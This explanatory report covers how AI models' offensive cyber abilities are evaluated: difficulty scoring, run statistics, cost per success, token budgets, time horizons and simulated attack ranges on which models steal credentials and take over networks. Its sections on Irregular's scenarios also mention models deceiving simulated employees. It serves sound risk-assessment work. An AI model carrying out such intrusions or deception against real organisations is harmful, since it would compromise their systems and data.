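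SOLVE+ score = planning score ÷ 5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

Each s is now a step score and n is the number of steps. The planning score is divided by 5, so it can add at most two points, a limit Irregular describes as its best current estimate. The total can exceed 10, although Irregular knows of no existing evaluation that difficult.

Under this formula, a long series of easy steps can add up to a medium scenario. Ten steps scored 3.0 each give 5.3 before planning is counted. The total therefore depends partly on how finely the author divides the work. If one author scores a task as one step at 3.0 and another splits it into two steps at 3.0 each, the second will get a higher total. Irregular's advice to build each step around one capability reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

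Irregular's worked example is a ten-step scenario published by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE based it on public reports about APT29, a hacking group that analysts widely attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The attacker first sends malware to many targets and takes whatever data it can reach. If a victim looks valuable, the attacker sets up quieter, longer-lasting access and moves to a second machine.

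The two hardest steps are moving to the second machine (3.4) and collecting and removing data from the first (3.0). One later collection step scores only 0.8, most of which comes from the need to stay hidden. Planning scores 4.2, which adds 0.84 to the scenario's total of 5.4. By this measure, a newcomer could handle any one of the steps, but the complete operation would need an experienced researcher.

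That seems plausible, but about two of the 5.4 points come from combining the steps and adding planning. Irregular offers no human results to show whether these additions are the right size. It applied SOLVE+ to the APT29 scenario as an illustration and didn't repeat the kind of comparison it had made with DownUnderCTF.

Irregular advises readers to look at the scores for separate steps and capabilities, and warned in an earlier preview for partners that the single score "may be misleading". For example, two scenarios can both score 5.4 even though one mainly tests reconnaissance and the other mainly tests exploit development, so a model might complete the first and fail the second.

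### Would two experts give the same score?

Irregular acknowledges that SOLVE scores are subjective and that experts may disagree about the same challenge. Scorers often judge how complicated a flaw is by comparing it with others they have seen, so their experience affects the score. They also need to know the challenge in detail, so outside experts have to spend time studying each one first, which limits how many they can score.

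With the smooth maximum, disagreements between scorers affect the result most when they concern the hardest part of a challenge. For the step with 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security, a second scorer who gave exploit development 4.0 would raise the result from 3.2 to 4.1, moving it from easy to medium. An extra point for operational security would raise it only to 3.6. Scorers therefore need to agree most closely on the hardest part, which may also be the part that fewest people understand.

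SOLVE+ uses narrower questions and written descriptions of each score to reduce disagreement. Irregular also requires a colleague to review the scores before it launches a new scenario. Review can catch mistakes, but a colleague who has already seen the first score may be reluctant to move far from it. Having several experts score the same challenges separately would be a better check. Irregular hasn't reported how closely its scorers agree when they work separately, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a half-point gap between two challenges reflects a real difference in difficulty.

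### Are challenges that are hard for people also hard for models?

SOLVE and SOLVE+ describe difficulty in terms of human skill. Irregular acknowledges that difficulty for models may differ from difficulty for people, and says it is unclear even in theory whether the two are similar.

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) compared human teams with AI models at a live university contest with 17 new challenges. They ran three Claude models in four harnesses, making 12 AI competitors. About 44% of human teams solved one logic challenge, compared with about 92% of the AI competitors. Human teams did better at reverse engineering. The AI competitors did best when they could write a program and run it, as in many cryptography challenges, and struggled when they had to keep interacting with a changing system. Many of the human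 players also had an AI assistant, so the difference between people and models working separately could be larger or smaller.

Some of the difficulty for a model comes from its harness. In the same contest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved between 3 and 12 of the 17 challenges depending on the harness. One reverse-engineering challenge involved a program that opened a window, but the model's environment had only a command line, and the model used up its budget trying to start the program. A person at an ordinary computer would have opened it easily, so a SOLVE scorer would have no reason to count this as an obstacle.

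Research on puzzles suggests that human difficulty ratings may predict difficulty for models better within one type of problem than across several. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) estimated how hard 100 puzzles were for people from their response times, and how hard they were for models from the amount of reasoning text. Within a family of puzzles, people and models largely agreed, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. Across all families, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic was the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model.

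If the same is true of hacking challenges, SOLVE might correctly predict which of two cryptography challenges a model will find harder, but not whether it will find a cryptography challenge harder than a web application one. A model's "level" would then depend on the mix of challenges in the test. This may already be happening in Irregular's atomic challenges, where GPT-5.6 Sol was far less successful at evasion than at network attacks, although Irregular rated every challenge in both families medium or hard. Evasion may be harder for models than its human rating suggests, or the evasion family may have contained more of the hard challenges.

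Difficulty can also be measured directly from models' results. In *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a test of how many distinct crashes a model can cause across 77 challenges, the results of three reference models determine how many points each challenge is worth. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* concedes that this is circular, because the same three models are then scored with those points, and plans to calculate the values from a larger group of models. Such a scale might predict the performance of similar models better than human judgement does, but its meaning would change as models improved. Officials also couldn't use it to judge how much human skill a model could replace.

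A human difficulty scale is still useful for estimating uplift, the gap between what someone could do alone and what a model enables them to do. Irregular suggests reading a SOLVE+ score this way. If a model completes a step that would normally need an expert, it gives a novice access to that ability, even if the step was easy for the model. But success on one expert-level challenge doesn't mean that the model will solve others with the same score, or even all the easier ones. In *AIRTBench*, people took an average of 1,296.5 hours (54 days) to solve one challenge, and three models each solved it in 10% of their runs. Those successes don't show that the models could do any other task that takes people 54 days.

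## How are repeated attempts turned into a result?

One successful run shows that a model can reach the goal at least occasionally, but one failed run is less informative, because the model could lack the ability or could just have taken a wrong turn that time. A model that solves a challenge in 10% of its runs, as three models did on one very long challenge in *AIRTBench*, would fail a single-run test nine times out of ten.

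Evaluators learn more from repeating some challenges than others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the American research non-profit METR, reports GPT-5's results on tasks, mostly in software, that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of these tasks, failed every run for another third and had mixed results on the rest. One run would have been enough for about two-thirds of the tasks, but METR could only identify them by repeating every task.

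### Summarising the runs

The simplest summary is the success rate over all runs. An evaluator can also average the success rates of the individual challenges, which gives every challenge equal weight. The two figures are identical if every challenge gets the same number of runs, but they can differ if the evaluator repeats less expensive challenges more often or discards crashed runs. A third summary, often written pass@k, counts the challenges that the model solved at least once in k runs.

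In this invented example, the choice of summary changes which model comes out ahead:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge 1 (20 runs) | 18 successes | 12 successes |
| Challenge 2 (5 runs) | 1 success | 5 successes |
| Challenge 3 (5 runs) | 1 success | 0 successes |
| Success rate over all runs | 67% | 57% |
| Average with equal weight for each challenge | 43% | 53% |
| Challenges solved at least once | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

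Model A has the higher overall rate because it did well on Challenge 1, which accounted for two-thirds of the runs. Model B has the higher rate when each challenge counts equally. Model A solved more challenges at least once, but it solved two of its three in only one run each, which could reflect luck or skill.

Even with equal weighting, the result still depends on the mix of challenges. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, 43 of which belonged to the two easiest of its four levels. A model that always solved those 43 and never solved anything harder would average 61%, so the average is easier to interpret alongside the results for each level.

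The number of challenges a model solves at least once depends heavily on how many times the evaluator runs it on each one. If the model's true success rate on a challenge is p, its chance of at least one success in k independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a true rate of 10%, that chance is 41% with five runs, 65% with ten and 88% with 20.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule to exclude lucky successes. It counts a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs. The model with a 10% success rate would meet this rule only 8% of the time.

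Publishing more than one summary shows both how wide a model's ability is and how reliable it is. GPT-6 Astra showed wide ability by solving 9 of the 10 scenarios in CyScenarioBench at least once, but it was still unreliable. Irregular reports that its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each scenario had equal weight, Astra succeeded on about two-thirds of its runs on the nine it could solve.

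### How far a small sample can mislead

Three successes in 10 runs give a success rate of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 65%. This is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which excludes only true rates that would make such a result very unlikely. A model with a true rate of 65% would have a 2.5% chance of three or fewer successes, and one with a true rate of 7% would have about the same chance of three or more. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval narrows to 21% to 40%.

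Many evaluations use a simpler formula based on the bell curve, which works poorly for small samples. If a model fails all 10 runs, that formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the model could never succeed. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the same result is 0% to 31%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. For three successes in 10 runs, the Wilson interval is 11% to 60%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that the Wilson interval and one type of Bayesian interval best combined accuracy and narrowness on simulated yes-or-no results.

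This uncertainty matters when evaluators compare models. An earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. If both had the same true success rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time, so these results are weak evidence that the model had improved. AISI had better evidence from a second range, which no model had finished until the newer version completed it three times.

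More runs reduce the uncertainty about a model's success rate on the challenges in a test, but not about how it would do on other challenges. An evaluator who runs three challenges 1,000 times each still knows little about the model's hacking ability in general. AISI accounts for both kinds of uncertainty in its estimates of task length by resampling. It draws a random set of tasks from its results, draws random runs for each task and recalculates the estimate. It does this 1,000 times, and the uncertainty band is the range that covers the middle 95% of the estimates.

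### What a success costs

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that evaluators should report the expected cost per success alongside the success rate. An attacker who can keep trying may care less about how often an attempt works than about how much they will spend before one does. Irregular estimates the expected cost per success by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successes. If each run costs $1 and 1% of runs succeed, the expected cost is $100. METR notes in a review of capability metrics that Erol and colleagues had proposed the same ratio in 2025 as "cost-of-pass".

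Irregular's published example gives one leading model's results on two challenges:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect use of a cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving between machines and exploiting a known vulnerability | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The model solved the second challenge more often, but each success cost about four times as much. Successful runs were cheaper than average because the model stopped when it reached the goal, while failed runs could continue to the turn limit. The limit was 100 turns for the first challenge and 1,000 for the second, which partly explains the difference in cost.

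Both success rates look low, but many criminals could afford $224 or $965. Irregular is considering attackers who target many systems and need to breach only a few. A failed attempt often leaves the target unchanged, so these attackers can try again, and they may face little risk of punishment. Defenders have to pick out the serious attempts from many failed attacks and ordinary traffic.

The argument is weaker for an attacker with one well-defended target. A failed attempt could alert the defenders, who might then close the route, so the chance of succeeding within the first few attempts matters more than the price. The attacker's costs may also differ from the evaluator's. A skilled group might build a more efficient harness, a novice might be unable to build any harness, and prices change. Irregular therefore suggests that evaluators report token counts as well as dollars.

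The expected cost is also only as precise as the success rate used to calculate it. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs in its example, but one success in 24 runs would produce a rate of about 4.16%. If that was the result, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000. If no run succeeds, the expected cost can't be calculated, and the evaluator can only report how much it spent before stopping. That amount matters because failing after $10,000 is much stronger evidence that the model can't do the task than failing after $2.

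A cost comparison between models can also leave out failures. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. DeepSeek's model was far cheaper on tasks it could reliably solve, but the comparison doesn't measure what an attacker would pay for a success on a harder one.

### What happens when models can work for longer

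Every evaluation stops a run at some point, so a model may fail only because it has run out of tokens. AISI and Irregular tested how much this matters in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026. Each ran models released by the end of November 2025 on some of its private challenges, with unusually high limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Because such long runs contain more text than a model can consider at once, AISI also gave the models a tool that condensed their earlier work.

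Evaluators can use one set of runs to measure success at several token budgets. They let every run continue to the highest limit, record how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded, and count the run as a success at every budget at least that large. METR cautions that this works only if the model would have behaved the same way under a smaller limit. A model told that its limit is small might skip some checks or choose a different approach.

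AISI found that success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. It gives the example of a model that rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also improved with larger budgets, but newer ones gained more. The samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely, and AISI couldn't separate the harness's contribution from the model's. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports a similar pattern on cyber ranges.

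McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, later analysed ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks, again with up to 50 million tokens, and learned whether it had completed the task. All ten were still improving at the limit, meaning their success rates were rising by more than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With 355 runs per model, a model needed only two successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens to meet this standard. The result is weak evidence about any one model, but it would be surprising for all ten to pass by luck.

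The newer models solved more of the hacking tasks, more consistently and with fewer output tokens. But AISI's *More compute, more capability* also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

An evaluator can also divide a fixed token budget among several short runs instead of using it all on one long run. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches outside cyber security. On a test of command-line tasks, models with 10 million tokens in total solved 66% of tasks in one long run and 72% in ten runs of a million tokens each. With less than about 5 million tokens in total, the single run did better, because each short run ended too soon. On advanced mathematics problems, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs even at the full budget. Hacking challenges might behave like either test, so an evaluator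 can't assume that ten short runs are a substitute for one long run.

### Choosing a budget

A small token budget saves money but can hide abilities that a patient attacker would discover. A large one may mean paying for many tokens that a model wastes after a fatal mistake. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit, and none cost more than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model, which a government institute can afford. Irregular's runs averaged less than $1 for easier challenges and up to $20 for most hard ones, although a few approached $100.

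AISI and Irregular suggest calculating the cost per success at several budgets and looking for the budget where it is lowest. At very low budgets, the cost is high because almost every run fails. It falls as more runs succeed, then rises again when the extra tokens mainly prolong attempts that still fail. Both evaluators found this pattern on their difficult challenges.

That budget is efficient, but it may not reveal everything a model can do. The hardest challenges may need longer runs, even if most of the extra spending is wasted, so an evaluator who wants to know what a well-funded attacker could achieve should set a higher budget. Irregular suggests tying the limit to the resources of a particular kind of attacker, which makes this choice explicit. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and reports how their results change, so readers can see whether a model was still improving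 when the test ended.

### How AISI estimates a time horizon

A success rate gives little sense of how large a task a model can handle, so AISI also uses its narrow challenges to estimate a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a chosen probability, where length is the time a human expert would need.

AISI first gives every task a human completion time. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, partly to make older and newer models comparable.

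Next, the institute fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. METR uses the same kind of curve for software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give its original equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the human completion time and p is the model's probability of success. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means p falls more steeply as tasks get longer. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar tasks, because models tend to solve or fail them together.

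The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses the chosen level of success. For 80%, the left side of the equation is ln 4, or about 1.39, so a model with α = 4.9 and β = 0.7 would have an 80% horizon of about 32 minutes. Its 50% horizon would be 128 minutes, so horizons are comparable only when they use the same success level. AISI focuses on 80%. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in its suite and the model has 2.5 million tokens for each.

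The 16 minutes is how long the task would take a human expert, and models usually finish several times faster. The human times are also inexact. Other experts might have been faster or slower, and AISI has only a few timed attempts at its longest tasks. METR thinks its own times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than professionals know about similar work in their own jobs.

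### How fast the horizon is growing

To estimate the rate of progress, AISI takes the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their time horizons. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length before answering first appeared. The revision raised the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to nearly sixfold.

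Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI said in May that it couldn't yet tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The 4.7-month estimate didn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Other researchers have produced similar estimates. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, limited models to 2 million tokens and compared them with ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 for the 50% horizon. AISI used METR's results on software tasks to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. These groups used different tasks, so their agreement makes rapid growth more credible, but they all used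 a similar method and may share its weaknesses.

One weakness of time horizons is that the same proportional increase in human time may not always bring the same increase in difficulty for models. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model could therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AISI's tasks may not follow the same pattern, but if they do, some of the apparent growth among earlier models came from passing through a range where difficulty hardly rises.

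The estimated growth also depends on the token budget. In a mid-2026 update, AISI compared time horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. With the larger budget, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the most capable models' horizons rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. On the logarithmic scale used for such trends, that would shorten a doubling time of 4 months to about 2.5 months.

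The low limit has this effect because models need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. In AISI's data, when a task takes people twice as long, the minimum number of tokens needed rises by roughly 60–100%. A fixed limit therefore stops models on the longest tasks first, and it affects newer models most because they are the ones that can solve those tasks.

### When the suite runs out of hard tasks

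An evaluator can locate a time horizon accurately only if the model fails often enough on the longer tasks. Mythos Preview never failed on AISI's six longest tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. A success-rate curve that falls to 80% at 20 hours would fit results like these almost as well as one that falls to 80% at 200 hours. Evaluators can therefore use the results to rule out a short horizon, but not to estimate the true one accurately.

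AISI's 14-hour estimate has this problem, because it is longer than any task in the suite the institute described in May. For its mid-2026 estimates, AISI used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme curves and so can give a finite answer even when a model rarely fails. The answer then depends partly on how strong the penalty is. The finding that a larger budget raises the horizon is much more secure than the 14-hour figure.

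METR has reached a similar limit with its software tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and METR doesn't give precise estimates above that length. A lower token limit would produce more failures, but the horizon would then measure what a model can do under increasingly artificial constraints. Longer tasks would be a better solution, but they are slow to build, and each timed attempt at a 40-hour task takes an expert a working week.

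## How are attacks that take many steps tested?

The longest task in AISI's narrow suite takes an expert 12 hours, but it is still one problem on a self-contained target. Someone attacking a company has to solve dozens of smaller problems on different machines and work out which to solve and in what order. Evaluators test this ability with scenarios, in which most steps depend on something the solver found or did earlier.

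### What a scenario adds

The designer of an atomic challenge has already made most of the strategic decisions. The solver knows what to attack, and the run ends soon after the exploit works. In a scenario, the solver has to choose a path through a network where some machines are valuable and others lead nowhere. Explaining in February 2025 why AISI was moving from flag challenges to cyber ranges, Ghanem said that contest challenges rarely contain convincing false leads or require much reconnaissance. Contest players would find that work boring, he said, but it is probably among the bottlenecks most worth measuring.

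The solver also has to remember what it has found. A password found on one machine may be useless until hours later, when the solver reaches a second machine that accepts it. In a long run, a model works partly from condensed notes about its earlier actions. If the notes leave out the password, the model may fail even though it can perform each step separately.

Recovering from failure matters more as the chain gets longer. A model that succeeds at each of 32 steps 95% of the time would finish only 19% of its runs if any failure ended the run. If it could retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, it would finish 92%. A second attempt rarely has quite the same chance, because whatever caused the first failure may still be there. Even so, two models that are equally good at individual steps could get very different results if only one recovers well.

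Irregular calls this combination of skills orchestration. According to its *CyScenarioBench*, models often do well on separate tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or fix their own errors.

### How Irregular builds its scenarios

Irregular starts from real cyber incidents. Its staff work out what decisions the attackers made and what constrained them, then draw an attack tree, a diagram of the routes to a goal. For each step, the tree records which skills the attacker needs and what they must already have. To read a database, for example, an attacker might need either an administrator's password or a flaw in the connected website, and each of those would have its own requirements. Irregular then builds a new network to match the tree, with a layout that isn't based on any published challenge, so a model can't succeed by remembering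 a solution.

CyScenarioBench has three levels, each of which contains the one before it:

| Level | What the model attempts | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A single action that needs one skill | Basic ability, with no need to plan |
| Path | Several steps along one branch of the attack tree | Planning and keeping track of a long run |
| Campaign | A full attack with several possible routes | Choosing between routes, adapting and recovering |

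An evaluator can compare the levels to find out why a model failed. If a model can do every task on a path separately but can't complete the path, it probably has trouble connecting the tasks.

The simulated organisations include websites, login pages, internal wikis and outdated systems. In some scenarios, the model has to extract login details from recordings of simulated meetings. In others, it can try to deceive simulated employees, who differ in how they communicate and how cautious they are. Monitoring tools respond to the attacker's actions, so a careless one can have consequences later in the run.

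Irregular records how a model fails as well as whether it succeeds. A model may lose track of the situation, choose the wrong branch, pursue a plan that can't work or give up on a problem it could have fixed. It may also act as if it holds a position in the network that it never reached. These records can show different weaknesses in two models with the same success rate. Irregular also measures how far a model's decisions depart from the best ones. This is harder to do well because, in a campaign with many routes, the designers may not know the best decision, and a model could take a good route that they hadn't considered.

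Irregular acknowledges that no simulation fully reproduces a working organisation, its defences or its people. The simulated employees seem especially uncertain, because a model's success at deceiving them depends on how suspicious the designers made them. Irregular also says it measures only coarsely how errors build up over a long run, and the benchmark doesn't yet fully cover attacks in which several AI agents coordinate. The scenarios have still shown differences between recent models. In September 2026, Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved one that no earlier OpenAI model could.

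### AISI's first two ranges

AISI builds its ranges from virtual machines, which are complete simulated computers running on a physical server. Most flag challenges use containers, which are lighter but share the operating system of their host machine. Ghanem said containers would have made it hard to include Windows or realistic network monitoring. He also said that ranges that software assembles from standard weaknesses seldom have a coherent story, in which, for example, a document on one machine reveals how another part of the network is organised.

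The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company. Its network has about 20 machines in four sections, according to AISI. The model starts with access to the network and has to take sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach the database, it must investigate the network, steal login details, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar programs operate. The designers divided the attack into 32 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues report are grouped into nine milestones.

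The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In such a range, evaluators may want to know whether the attacker can affect equipment, and finding a secret string can't show that. Ghanem said AISI might need to emulate an industrial controller to check.

The model loses nothing by setting off security alerts in either range, so it can scan the network noisily or try many passwords without being caught.

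### Seven models over eighteen months

AISI compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on both ranges. With 10 million tokens per run, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. Each generation did better than the one before it at the same token budget. The best single run, with a larger budget, reached step 22.

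Progress on Cooling Tower was much slower. The most recent models were the first to complete any steps reliably, but they averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven, and no run got past the third.

On The Last Ones, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. AISI points out that an attacker needs no technical skill to use a larger budget, because they only have to pay for a longer run.

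Longer runs get expensive, though. Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps at 100 million tokens, six more than at 10 million. If it kept gaining six steps per tenfold increase, it would need several hundred times as many tokens to finish all 32. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so one complete attack would cost roughly $40,000, or more if the later steps are harder. A better model completed the attack for much less.

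There is also less evidence about large token budgets than about small ones. In the results AISI published in April 2026, several models had 10 or 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had no runs at the larger limit, so nobody can tell from these results how much the extra tokens would have helped them.

### The first complete attacks

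In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It finished the attack in 3 of its 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps across all 10, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps combines three complete runs with seven incomplete ones. The complete runs contributed 96 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average. Most of Mythos Preview's advantage therefore came from the runs in which it got past the obstacles that stopped it in the others. A model that always reached step 22 and never finished would have the same average but be a much less capable attacker.

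Mythos Preview didn't complete Cooling Tower, but AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network it had to cross first, so the runs revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. When a scenario's steps must be completed in a fixed order, evaluators learn nothing about a model's ability on the steps after the one it fails.

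The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI also reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier figure of 2 in 10, and no completions of Cooling Tower. With so few runs, one extra success barely changes any estimate of the model's ability.

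By July, when AISI and CAISI published their joint report on Kimi K3, the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps on The Last Ones. That leaves little room for higher scores, but the range can still distinguish between weaker models. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI couldn't tell from its progress whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or struggled to sustain a long plan. An atomic challenge built around that step might help show which.

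### What a step count measures

A step count gives partial credit, which a flag can't, so evaluators can see progress long before any model finishes the attack. But because some steps are much harder than others, it is a mistake, though an easy one, to read the count as a percentage of the work.

A model that reaches step 22 of The Last Ones has completed 69% of the attack's 32 steps. In its study of seven models, AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those 22 steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so the model has covered about 43% of the expert's time. The expert would spend an average of about 16 minutes on each of the first 22 steps and 48 minutes on each of the last ten. A model that moves from step 22 to step 27 has probably achieved more than one that moves from step 5 to step 10, but the two gains look the same on a chart of steps completed.

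A run's score also depends on how the designers divide the attack into steps. The same run would have scored differently if they had split one difficult action into three steps or combined three easy ones into one. Grouping the steps into milestones makes the results easier to follow, but the milestones may not be equally hard either. Irregular's SOLVE+ addresses this more directly by scoring the difficulty of each step.

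The time a human would need is an imperfect alternative, because AISI's estimate has changed. The study gave 14 hours for The Last Ones, but AISI's posts of April and July 2026 give about 20. Neither post explains the increase. AISI may have consulted more experts, timed someone on the range or changed the range itself, and each would affect comparisons with older results differently.

The revision also makes it unclear how much of the work the first 22 steps represent. They account for 30% of the total time if all six extra hours belong to the last ten steps, and 60% if all six belong to the first 22. Both figures are below 69%, the share of steps completed, so the step count overstates how much of the attack a run that stops there has completed. Even an exact human time wouldn't show how hard the remaining steps are for a model. The number of complete runs avoids these problems and is the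 better measure once models can finish the attack.

### Zero Energy

After the Mythos Preview results, AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber security, and built several harder ranges. The hardest is Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The work took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

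The network has three separate parts, for corporate work, management, and research and development. Each has its own Active Directory forest, a self-contained set of accounts and permissions in Microsoft's system for managing Windows networks. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists some of the other defences:

- single sign-on, which lets a company control access to many services through one login system
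- a dedicated workstation for the most powerful administrator accounts
- signed or encrypted traffic inside the network
- endpoint protection on individual machines

The Last Ones contains a planted chain of weaknesses that leads to the goal. Zero Energy has no planted route, so a model had to find one that the designers hadn't intended. This makes success more impressive, but it also means that AISI presumably had no reference solution with which to check that the range could be solved. If every model had failed, AISI wouldn't have known whether the models lacked the ability or the network was secure.

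Each model started on a machine with common hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login details for the company's accounts. Its objective was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain. As proof, it had to recover the scrambled form in which Windows stores the main administrator's password. This served the same purpose as a flag. AISI told the models the objective but gave them no hints about how to reach it.

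| Model | Complete attacks | Median time per run | Median cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra completed only 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

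GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, though the 95% confidence interval still includes a true success rate as low as 74%. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI used as a control, is clear. Progress has also been fast. In April, the best model finished a much easier range in fewer than a third of its runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, which is within the 100 million that AISI allowed on that easier range.

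The range can no longer separate the two Astra models by success rate, but the newer one took about a third of the time and cost less than half as much. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to "hold for a lot longer".

AISI also saw behaviour that none of its earlier ranges had produced. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them and combined what they had learned on different systems. When existing tools didn't work, the models repaired them or built new ones. They drew on cryptography and detailed knowledge of operating systems and network protocols. A range like Zero Energy is better suited to testing this kind of research because it has no planted route, so a model can't get far by recognising a standard weakness and applying a standard technique.

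### How the test conditions affected the result

AISI warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results don't reflect how the models perform with their cyber safeguards in place, because it switched those safeguards off for the tests. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release.

Some conditions made the network easier to attack than its list of defences suggests. The endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to the attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluations include such active defenders. The Windows machines also lacked updates released from September 2026 onward, which a company that kept its systems current would have installed by the time of the test.

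AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections that isolate sensitive parts of the system, including Credential Guard, which protects stored login details. These protections didn't work well with nested virtualisation, which means running one virtual machine inside another. The models' goal was to obtain a stored login secret, so the missing protections could have mattered, depending on the route each model took.

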